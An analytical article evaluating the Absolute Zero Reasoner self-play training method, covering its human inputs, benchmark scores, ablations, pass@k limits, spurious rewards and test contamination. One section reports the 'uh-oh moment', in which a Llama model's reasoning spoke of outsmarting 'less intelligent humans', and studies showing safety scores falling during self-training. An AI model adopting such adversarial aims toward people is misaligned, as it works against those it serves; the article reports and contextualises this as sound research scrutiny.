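AZR removes two of the six human inputs from the reasoning stage: the set of tasks and the reference answers. The model writes the problems, and Python computes the answers. People still set the limits within which the model chooses problems. They decided that every problem would concern a Python program and that there would be three types of problem, and they supplied the identity function.

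The largest remaining input is pretraining text. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the Qwen2.5 models that AZR starts from trained on 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for the previous generation. Zhao and colleagues got their best results from the Coder versions, which had trained on far more code. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, report that these versions trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, of which 70 per cent were code, 20 per cent general text and 10 per cent mathematics. The code came from public GitHub projects in 92 programming languages, and Common Crawl supplied tutorials, documentation and blogs about programming. AZR also works with Llama 3.1, which Meta likewise pretrained on a very large body of text.

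AZR trains the model on 192,000 of its own responses over 500 rounds. Even if every response reached the maximum length of 8,096 tokens, the total would be about 1.6 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of what Qwen2.5 had already been trained on. A small amount of reinforcement learning can still change a model's behaviour considerably. But almost all of the model's knowledge of Python, including what a program is and which problems programmers find interesting, comes from pretraining.

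In two of the paper's informal demonstrations, it is hard to tell reasoning from memory. Zhao and colleagues turned a well-known logic puzzle into an abduction problem. One person knows the sum of two numbers, another knows their product, and a short conversation between them is enough to identify the numbers. AZR's 14-billion-parameter Coder model correctly answered 4 and 13, and said it had found them "after detailed analysis or by running the code". It showed no analysis and had no means of running code. The answer has been in print for decades, so the model may well have remembered it. In the other demonstration, the model solved a Sudoku, and its completed grid was identical to the one in Wikipedia's article on Sudoku.

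People also built the verifier. They wrote Python itself, the code that runs each program safely, the list of banned modules and the rules for comparing answers. AZR could not work without such an environment, and the choice of Python largely determines what the model can practise.

The training design is also human work, most visibly in the six prompts, one for each combination of role and problem type. The proposer's prompts for deduction and abduction describe the task as an "I.Q. test" and instruct the model to write programs that need several steps of reasoning. They also list techniques that could make a program difficult, such as recursion, dynamic programming and backtracking, which students learn in computer science courses. The model therefore starts with a description of hard programming problems from the prompts and thousands of examples from pretraining, so it doesn't have to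 discover what such problems look like.

The sixth input is the set of test problems used to choose the design. Zhao and colleagues judged several of the rejected designs by the trained models' scores on human-written tests. For instance, they dropped the LeetCode seeds after comparing scores in coding and mathematics.

The paper's wording became more precise between versions, but not fully precise. Zhao and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that the model improves without relying on "any external data".

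In the version for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, Zhao and colleagues changed this to "any external human or distillation data". Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's output. The new phrase allows for the feedback that AZR gets from Python, which comes from outside the model. But three sentences later, the same abstract still contains the older claim that AZR trained "entirely without external data".

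Even the narrower phrase leaves out pretraining, which for Qwen2.5 included distillation as well as human text. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the Qwen team used two 72-billion-parameter models from the previous generation to write extra training text, particularly in mathematics, code and general knowledge.

Later work has used the label even more loosely. *MORE* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose self-play draws on AZR's. Its table of results lists the system under "No Curated Data", but before self-play begins, the model trains on 10,800 examples adapted from AQuA-RAT, an existing collection of algebra problems with the kind of worked solutions that the zero setting had removed.

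## What AZR's scores show against models trained on human problems

Zhao and colleagues tested AZR on nine sets of human-written problems and compared it with models trained on problems people supplied. Their best 7-billion-parameter model, AZR-Coder-7B, had the highest overall average. It led narrowly in coding but trailed in mathematics. All the models started from base models released in 2024, so the scores are useful for comparing training methods but not for judging what AI can do now.

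### The nine tests

Three of the tests measure coding and six measure mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by AZR-Coder-7B and by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the base model it started from.

| Test | Type of problem | Before AZR | After AZR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Short Python functions to write from a description | 80.5 | 83.5 |
| MBPP+ | Basic Python exercises | 69.3 | 69.6 |
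| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, May 2023 to February 2025 | 19.9 | 31.7 |
| AIME 2024 | A hard American school competition | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | The same competition a year later | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| AMC 2023 | An easier American school competition | 40.0 | 57.5 |
| MATH-500 | Competition problems of mixed difficulty | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Minerva | University-level mathematics and science | 17.3 | 36.4 |
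| OlympiadBench | Olympiad problems | 21.9 | 38.2 |

Zhao and colleagues describe all nine tests as out-of-distribution, meaning they differ in kind from the problems AZR trains on. This is clearly true of the mathematics tests but less clearly true of the coding tests, because AZR already trains on induction problems, in which it writes a Python function to fit a description and some examples.

The overall score is the average of two averages:

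overall = (coding average + mathematics average) / 2

AZR-Coder-7B averages 61.6 in coding and 39.1 in mathematics, and the paper averages these two figures to get an overall score of 50.4. Because there are three coding tests and six mathematics tests, each coding test counts twice as much as each mathematics test. This helps AZR against its closest rival, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which is better at mathematics. AZR leads by 1.8 points overall. If all nine tests counted equally, it would still lead, but only by 46.6 to 46.3.

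### The main comparison

The next table gives the main results for models with about 7 billion parameters. "Instruct" is the base model after Qwen trained it further to follow instructions.

| Model | Starting model | Problems or examples supplied | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZR-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
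| CodeR1-12k | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| AZR-Base-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.15 million | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,500 | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 |
| AceCoder-Rule | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| PRIME-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

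AZR-Coder-7B comes first mainly because it is fairly good at both coding and mathematics. Its coding average is only 0.3 points above CodeR1-12k's, and three models score higher in mathematics. The best of these, PRIME-Zero, scores 45.8 in mathematics but 37.2 in coding.

The starting models make these results harder to interpret. The paper is inconsistent about which one PRIME-Zero used, listing the Coder model in its main table and the Math model, shown here, in its appendix. CodeR1-12k started from an Instruct model, which had already learned from worked answers, so it is not strictly in the zero setting.

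### Models with the same starting point

AZR-Coder-7B started from a stronger coding model than Open-Reasoner-Zero did. Before reinforcement learning, its Coder base model averaged 56.6 in coding, compared with 52.0 for Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model, Qwen2.5-7B. This 4.6-point difference could account for most of the 6.0-point gap in coding between the two finished models.

A fairer comparison uses models that all began as plain Qwen2.5-7B. Among these, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained on human problems, scores 48.6 and AZR scores 46.8. Open-Reasoner-Zero leads by 0.4 points in coding and 3.2 in mathematics. AZR scores half a point above SimpleRL-Zoo, which was trained on 8,500 human problems. It also matches Qwen's Instruct model, which was trained on a million worked examples and another 150,000 for reinforcement learning, though Qwen trained that model for many uses besides these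 tests.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B are similar. The base model scores 16.0 overall, compared with 19.2 after AZR training and 20.5 after SimpleRL training on human mathematics problems. SimpleRL again scores higher than AZR in both subjects.

AZR compares better with models that started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The paper compares it with only two of these, both versions of AceCoder trained on 22,000 coding problems, and AZR beats the stronger one by about six points overall. Most of the difference is in mathematics, which AceCoder was not trained on. The paper includes no model from this base trained on human mathematics problems, so it can't show whether such problems would have worked better than AZR's own.

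The lead over CodeR1-12k in coding may also come from the starting model. CodeR1-12k finished 5.0 points above the ordinary Instruct model's coding average of 56.3, and AZR-Coder-7B improved on its own base model by the same 5.0 points. (CodeR1-12k actually began from a variant of Instruct whose score the paper does not give, so this comparison is approximate.)

Zhao and colleagues also trained AZR for more steps than is usual in the zero setting. They argue that AZR can use the extra training because its problems keep changing, whereas a model trained for a long time on a fixed set may overfit, improving on those problems without getting better at new ones. Being able to use more training may be a real advantage of self-set problems, but AZR's scores still reflect both the extra training and the different source of problems.

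Overall, AZR seems to do about as well as models trained on a small set of human problems and somewhat worse than models trained on a large one. This is still a considerable achievement for a method that received no problems beyond the identity function.

### How much could be luck

Zhao and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each problem. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, to make the results reproducible. But a single attempt is a rough measure of ability when a test is short. Each year's AIME set combines two 15-problem papers, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. AZR-Coder-7B solved six problems from 2024 (20 per cent) and three from 2025 (10 per cent).

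A standard formula gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For AIME 2024, p is 0.2 and n is 30, so the standard error is about 7 points. The other three mathematics tests are longer, so AZR's standard errors on them are only 2 to 3 points. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) lists 500 problems for MATH-500, 272 for Minerva and 675 for OlympiadBench. The standard error is about 2 points for the average of all six mathematics tests and therefore about 1 point for the overall score, before adding any uncertainty from coding.

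A lead of 1.8 points could therefore be partly or wholly luck, although some of the error cancels because all the models were tested on the same problems. The 0.3-point lead in coding is even weaker evidence, because it is equivalent to fewer than two of the 164 problems in HumanEval+.

Measurements on other models support this caution. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds, the numbers that control a program's random choices. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. Greedy decoding avoids this source of variation, but not all others. Changing only the hardware moved one 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score by up to 6 points. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also warns that answers can vary even when the randomness setting is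 zero. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests.

They also retested four of AZR's rivals, with ten runs on the short tests and three on the longer ones. The table compares their average mathematics scores with the single-attempt scores that Zhao and colleagues report.

| Model | One attempt | Several runs |
|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero | 44.3 | 43.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 41.6 | 43.0 |
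| SimpleRL-Zoo | 38.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.0 | 37.2 |

The two teams used different settings, yet their averages agree to within 1.5 points and put the models in the same order. Single attempts are therefore enough to detect large differences, such as AZR's gains of 7 and 10 points over its two 7-billion-parameter base models, but not to rank models a point or two apart. The retest came out a month before AZR, so it has no figure for AZR.

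### Worked solutions and newer models

The zero setting excludes imitating a stronger model, which may be the most effective way to improve a small one. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested OpenThinker-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1. It averaged 51.6 on the same six mathematics tests, about 12 points above AZR-Coder-7B. So AZR was not the best at mathematics even among models built on Qwen2.5. However, AZR doesn't need a stronger model to copy, an advantage that matters most to developers whose models are already among the best.

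Small models have also improved a lot since 2024. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), OLMo-3-7B-Think solves about 70 per cent of AIME 2024 and 66 per cent of AIME 2025. AZR-Coder-7B, which has about the same number of parameters, solves 20 and 10 per cent. Even Qwen3-1.7B, a quarter of the size, solves about 45 and 37 per cent. The OLMo and Qwen3 models write much longer answers, averaging roughly 17,000 to 19,000 tokens on these tests, whereas AZR's training capped responses at 8,096.

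Researchers now compare newer base models, such as Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3.5 in *No Second Run* (2026). *R-Diverse* (2026) also applies the AZR method to newer models than Qwen2.5, using Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, as a baseline for a newer form of self-play.

### From coding practice to mathematics

AZR trains only on Python programs, but most of its improvement is in mathematics. Its mathematics average rises by 10.9 points when it starts from the plain 7-billion-parameter base model and by 15.2 when it starts from the Coder version. Its coding average rises by 3.2 and 5.0 points, respectively.

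Zhao and colleagues contrast these gains with those of six models trained on supplied coding problems, whose mathematics scores rose by only 0.65 points on average. They conclude that models learn more general reasoning from problems they set themselves. However, four of the six started from Instruct models, which were already good at mathematics and had less room to improve. The two AceCoder models that started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, as AZR-Coder-7B did, gained about 4 points. Even in this fairer comparison, AZR-Coder-7B's gain of 15.2 points is nearly four times as large.

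Part of the explanation may be the type of problem rather than who wrote it. AceCoder practised writing programs, while AZR's deduction and abduction problems also require it to track intermediate values over many steps, as in a long calculation. AZR's responses grew longer during training, especially on abduction problems. Human-written programs could provide the same practice, but the paper doesn't test this, because in the LeetCode experiment people supplied only the starting programs and the model wrote the rest.

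The improvement in coding is less even. AZR-Coder-7B gained 11.8 points on LiveCodeBench but only 0.3 on MBPP+. On HumanEval+, AZR made some models worse. The plain 7-billion-parameter model fell from 73.2 to 71.3, and the plain 14-billion-parameter model fell from 78.0 to 70.7, solving 12 fewer problems. AZR can therefore improve a model on hard contest problems while making it less reliable at writing short, ordinary functions.

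Zhao and colleagues also suggest that models better at coding gain more from AZR training. The Coder base model began 3.6 points behind the plain one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Its larger gain fits this idea, but its final lead equals little more than one AIME problem.

### Larger models gain more

Zhao and colleagues applied AZR to Coder models of three sizes:

| Parameters | Coding before and after | Maths before and after | Overall gain |
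|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | +5.7 |
| 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | +10.2 |
| 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | +13.2 |

On tests of predicting a program's input or output, which closely resemble AZR's own problems, the two larger models also kept improving after the 3-billion-parameter model plateaued at about 200 training steps. Zhao and colleagues see this as an encouraging sign that AZR will work better on bigger models.

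The trend comes entirely from mathematics, since the gain in coding is largest for the middle size. It also depends on the oddly weak starting score of the 14-billion-parameter base model, which is worse at mathematics than the 7-billion-parameter one and solves none of the 60 AIME problems. If it had matched the smaller model's mathematics score of 23.9, its overall gain would have been about 11.4 points instead of 13.2.

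For the plain Qwen2.5 models, the gain is 7.0 points at 7 billion parameters and about 8.0 at 14 billion, a much smaller difference between sizes. Larger models may well benefit more from AZR, but three sizes of one model family are too few to predict the effect on a model hundreds of times larger.

### How much comes from learning to ask

WIRED's headline presented AZR as a model that learns by asking itself questions. This could mean that it benefits from answering its own questions or from learning to ask better ones. Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of AZR matter by running ablations, experiments that each remove one part of a system. All of these started from plain Qwen2.5-7B.

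| Version | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no AZR training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction problems only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Deduction and abduction, no induction | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| No past problems shown to the proposer | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| Proposer not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full AZR | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

In the version with an untrained proposer, the model still writes all its own problems but gets no reward for setting ones of suitable difficulty. This version scores 45.4, which is 5.6 points above the base model. Full AZR gains 7.0 points, so about four-fifths of the improvement remains without training the proposer.

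The remaining 1.4 points are also uncertain. They come mostly from a 2.4-point difference in mathematics, equivalent to about four AIME problems across the six tests. Zhao and colleagues report one score for each version, so the difference may be partly luck. They conclude that training the proposer helps but "may not be the most critical factor for now". They suggest one reason may be that training for one role interferes with the other.

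Other parts of the design seem to matter more. Training on only deduction problems lowers the score to 43.3, which erases half the full gain. Giving the proposer a fixed prompt without its past problems lowers the score by 3.0 points, more than twice the drop from leaving the proposer untrained. Zhao and colleagues think the past examples help the model cover a wider range of problems. These choices affect mathematics much more than coding, where all five trained versions score within a point of one another.

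The ablations support the modest reading of WIRED's headline, that a model can improve a great deal by solving varied problems it wrote itself, provided Python checks the answers. There is only weak evidence that it improves by learning to ask better questions, though the experiment doesn't rule this out. Since the model uses the same parameters to write and solve problems, training it to solve them may also change the ones it writes, even when nothing rewards it for writing better ones.

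### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of the Llama-3.1-8B run, while planning a new problem, the model wrote that it would design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this unsettling passage the "uh-oh moment" and report several such passages from the Llama model.

The passage is less alarming in context. The proposer's prompt calls for a difficult puzzle to give a "test subject" as an I.Q. test, so trying to outsmart whoever reads it is an exaggerated version of the assignment. The model then wrote another Python problem, and the passage is not evidence of a lasting goal. It does show that the model's written reasoning can drift in unintended directions when rewards depend only on the problem and the solver's answers.

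Zhao and colleagues list safety as a limitation because they did not address how to manage a system made of self-improving parts. They conclude that AZR reduces the need for people to choose problems but still requires human oversight.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared the released 7- and 14-billion-parameter AZR models with the Qwen models they started from. It used established safety tests such as HarmBench, which measures how often a model responds safely to harmful requests. All the AZR models scored lower than before self-training. The researchers then ran AZR themselves for 200 steps on the plain and Coder 7-billion-parameter models, testing every ten steps, and the safety scores tended to fall as training went on.

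These results don't prove that self-set problems caused the decline, because neither AZR nor ordinary RLVR on mathematics problems rewards a model for refusing a request. Some of the decline may reflect greater competence, since a base model that gives a useless answer to a harmful request may count as safe. Still, the decline shows that a model can get better at reasoning and less safe during the same training run.

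Similar trade-offs appear in other self-improving systems. *SEABench* (2026) tests AI agents that adapt through experience. Agents that had adapted usually completed more tasks than those that had not, but they failed on safety more often, in 32 per cent of attempts compared with 24 per cent.

Shao and colleagues point to a difficulty specific to systems that generate their own training data. When people choose the problems, they can inspect them in advance and add examples of safe behaviour. AZR writes its problems as it trains, so its developers would have to build such safeguards into the training loop or monitor the model while it runs.

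## Does AZR add abilities that its base model lacked?

AZR makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have become more reliable at problems it already solved occasionally. If AZR only improves reliability, its gains will stop once the model reliably solves every problem it could sometimes solve after pretraining.

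### Counting success over many attempts

To separate the two, researchers give each model many attempts at every problem and calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model succeeds with probability s each time, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Nobody knows s exactly, so researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k attempts would include a correct one:

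pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a base model and a trained model each make 100 attempts at two problems:

| Model | Correct on problem A | Correct on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 2 | 2% | 75% |
| Trained | 60 | 0 | 30% | 50% |

If 50 of the base model's 100 attempts are picked at random, the chance that they miss both correct ones is (50 × 49) / (100 × 99), or about 25 per cent. The trained model got problem A wrong only 40 times, so any 50 of its attempts at A include a correct one, but it never solved problem B. The trained model is far better for a user who wants one answer, but the base model is ahead from 30 attempts upwards.

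### An independent study of AZR

In October 2025 Justin Chae, Md Tanvirul Alam and Nidhi Rastogi published *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*. They ran AZR's code on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and measured pass@k on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and AIME. AZR did better than the base model with few attempts but worse with many.

The base model's lead at large k was not statistically significant, so AZR may have lost nothing. Chae and colleagues suggest that AZR preserves the base model's range better than ordinary RLVR does, perhaps because its problems keep changing. However, their pass@k curves show only AZR and its base models, so they rely on other people's experiments for the comparison with ordinary RLVR.

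They also conclude that the base model still limits what AZR can do. The curves fit that conclusion but don't prove it. A trained model can have the same pass@k as its base model because it solves the same problems, or because it solves some new ones and fails an equal number that the base model solved.

The study also tracked entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Entropy fell during AZR training, as in ordinary RLVR, but stayed higher in a 3-billion-parameter run that left the proposer untrained. Within ordinary AZR, the proposer's output remained more varied than the solver's. Some fall is healthy, because a model should give correct answers high probability. But lower entropy makes unusual solutions rarer, and training can only reward solutions that the model generates.

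The proposer learned to set harder problems. Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction problems from different points in training and had AZR-Coder-7B and its base model attempt each one eight times. Problems from later in training were harder and led to longer answers. AZR-Coder-7B also adjusted the length of its answers to the difficulty more than the base model did.

They then tried a different reward for the proposer, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time:

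r_propose = 1 − 2 · |r̄ − 0.5|

As before, r̄ is the solver's success rate. A problem the solver gets right once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.25 instead of AZR's 0.875, while one it gets right four times gets 1 instead of 0.5. Another self-play system, R-Zero, had used this reward successfully, but it lowered AZR's final accuracy by 2 per cent.

Chae and colleagues nevertheless call the proposer the critical component of AZR. Their results better support the weaker claim that the solver needs varied and increasingly hard problems, but the exact reward for writing them matters little. This agrees with the original ablation, in which most of the gain remained when the proposer was not trained.

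AZR left about 45.7 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's parameters unchanged. It changed more parameters than RLVR did in public models with the same base, but fewer than training to imitate worked solutions did. Changing more parameters does not by itself mean that a model learned more.

### The same doubt about ordinary RLVR

AZR's creators had reason to expect this pattern. Three of them, Yang Yue, Andrew Zhao and Gao Huang, also contributed to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which appeared a month earlier. It compared base and RLVR-trained models from several families on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models did better at large k. The paper also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning.

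They did find a method that adds new patterns of reasoning: distillation from a stronger model, which AZR rules out by design.

High pass@k scores can overstate a model's ability, because a model with enough attempts can succeed by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 63 per cent chance of producing the right answer to a problem at least once in 1,000 attempts. Coding tests are less vulnerable, since a random program is very unlikely to pass a set of checks.

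### The argument that training cannot go beyond the base model

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, give a theoretical reason why RLVR might never produce a truly new solution. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the base model gives response y to problem x, and π(y | x) the probability after training. The support of a model is the set of correct responses to which it gives any probability above zero. Their theorem states that

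support(π) ⊆ support(q)

In words, training cannot add a correct response that the base model had no chance of producing. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model learns only from responses that it produces itself.
2. If a correct response has zero probability, the model never produces it, so it never earns a reward.
3. The update changes the relative weights of the responses the model can produce, and leaves the missing one at zero.
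4. The same is true of every later update.

Chae and colleagues apply this argument to AZR. They write one round of training as

πₜ₊₁(y | x) = (1 − γ) · πₜ(y | x) · w(y, x) / Z(x) + γ · μ(y | x)

The weight w reflects the reward, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The last term mixes in responses from another source, μ, in proportion γ. AZR has no such source, so γ is 0, and a response that starts with zero probability still has zero probability after training. Having the model write its own problems doesn't change this, because the theorem applies to each problem x separately.

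The theorem's weakness is that it rules out only texts to which the base model gives zero probability. Language models calculate token probabilities with a function called softmax, which never returns exactly zero. Every text a model can write therefore has some probability, including a correct proof of a very hard mathematical result, so the theorem rules out none of them. Wu, Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that exact zeros rarely occur in practice. They later softened their subtitle from "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin".

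They also offer a more practical version, which counts a response as reachable only if its probability exceeds a small threshold, such as one in 10,000. This threshold is an obstacle for AZR because its solver writes only 96,000 answers during training. Even if every problem had a solution that rare, the solver would find one only about ten times. The proposer also gets no reward for problems the solver never gets right, which steers AZR away from the problems where a new ability would show most clearly.

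Even so, rare solutions can become more common over many rounds of training. Chae and colleagues argue that the total probability of all responses below the threshold can grow by at most a constant factor C in each round, but this growth can compound. If C were 1.02, the bound would allow a 20,000-fold increase over AZR's 500 rounds. The version by Wu, Xuan and colleagues assumes that the trained model stays close to the base model overall, which AZR does not enforce because it has no penalty for diverging.

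The formula also assumes that training can change the probability of each response in isolation. In a real model, all responses depend on the same parameters, so practice on one problem affects others. Suppose a problem needs 20 steps and the model gets each step right 60 per cent of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raised the success rate per step to 95 per cent, the model would solve the long problem 36 per cent of the time, even if it had never solved that problem during training. A proposer that sets gradually harder problems could in principle produce this kind of improvement.

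The theory also doesn't explain why trained models sometimes do worse than base models at large k. In an appendix, Wu, Xuan and colleagues prove that ideal training with right-or-wrong rewards multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which is at least 1, so pass@k can't fall for any k. The losses must come from features of real training that the proof leaves out, such as the limited number of attempts and the shared parameters.

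### What models gain and lose in practice

Wu, Xuan and colleagues also counted the individual problems that models solved before and after reinforcement learning. They gave the two 14-billion-parameter models below up to 4,096 attempts per problem, and the smaller OLMo model 256.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Newly solved | No longer solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
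| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

All three gained some problems but lost more. Longer training sometimes increased the net loss. In a run that started from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the trained model had gained 13 Olympiad problems and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

Some of these changes may be luck, because a model that fails thousands of times may still be able to solve a problem. After 8,192 failures in a row, the 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate is about one in 2,700. The checkers also look mainly at final answers, so a correct guess can count as a solution.

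The best-known evidence on the other side is ProRL, a model that Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained with unusually long reinforcement learning in 2025. They argued that earlier studies had concentrated on subjects such as mathematics, where base models may already have had too much practice. On puzzles that the starting model found hard, they reported large gains even at high k. Wu, Xuan and colleagues retested ProRL on several kinds of puzzle and found some striking improvements:

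| Puzzle | Starting model, one attempt | Starting model, many attempts | ProRL, one attempt | ProRL, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring with 20 points | 0% | 90.1% (4,096) | 88.1% | 100% |
| Dice | 0% | 100% (8,192) | 18.0% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2.4% | 34.5% (16,384) | 9.7% | 49.2% |

In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. ProRL solves nearly as many of these puzzles in one attempt as the starting model does in 4,096. This is consistent with the theorem, because the starting model gave the solutions some probability. But users wouldn't wait for thousands of attempts without knowing which was right, so for most practical purposes ProRL has a new ability.

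On Boxnet, ProRL is still about 15 points ahead after 16,384 attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues cleaned up badly formatted answers before marking them, so formatting is unlikely to explain the whole gap. ProRL did worse on other tasks. On a leg-counting puzzle, it solved 30 per cent with two attempts and no more with 16.

These results are encouraging for AZR but don't settle whether it adds abilities that its base model lacked. ProRL started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek's R1, whereas AZR starts from a base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base, if the problems follow a planned progression, or curriculum. AZR's proposer is supposed to provide one, but Chae and colleagues' curves show no sign that it has extended the model's range.

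### Random rewards also raised Qwen's scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen models' scores can improve for reasons other than what the rewards taught, contrary to what the argument so far has assumed. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems for 300 steps with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4 per cent before training.

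| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing; rewards were random | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The effect was much weaker on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. Random and wrong-answer rewards also did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. On plain Qwen2.5-7B, one of AZR's starting models, every reward except the random one clearly helped.

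The researchers traced part of the effect to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python to work through a problem but doesn't run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65 per cent of its answers and got 60.9 per cent of those right, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. After training, even with random rewards, it reasoned in code more than 90 per cent of the time. This can't explain the whole improvement, because using code in every answer with the same accuracy as before would have raised the model's score by only 11.5 points, to 60.9 per cent, and it actually rose by 21.4 points.

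In the February 2026 revision, Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which caps how far one update can change a token's probability. AZR also uses clipping. Upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel out when rewards are random, but clipping can upset that balance. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit takes effect and the token becomes more likely on average. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

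Other researchers dispute this account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives more importance to the starting model and the prompt, since a random reward can strengthen useful behaviour if the prompt already brings it out. In its experiments with an OLMo-2 model trained on strings of random tokens, the outcome depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

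### Qwen had seen some of the test problems

A simpler explanation is that the model had memorized test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 per cent of each test problem and checked how often they completed the rest word for word. The table includes five of the tests that Zhao and colleagues used for AZR, and a newer test, LiveMathBench.

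| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6 per cent of the incomplete MATH-500 problems correctly. To do this, it almost certainly had to have seen many of them in pretraining, possibly with their solutions, since developers store test problems on GitHub and other public sites.

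Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, each a random expression with up to 20 steps, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 5-step and 10-step problems. The model improved steadily when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards made training unstable and didn't reliably improve performance, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. They conclude that random rewards had mainly helped Qwen recall memorised answers.

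The experiment is also evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than improve reliability. When trained with correct rewards, the model surpassed the best of 16 attempts it made before training, apparently by combining single steps it already performed well into longer calculations. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that it couldn't have done the longer calculations before training. Besides using novel problems, the researchers departed from ordinary RLVR by giving partial credit for answers close to the right number.

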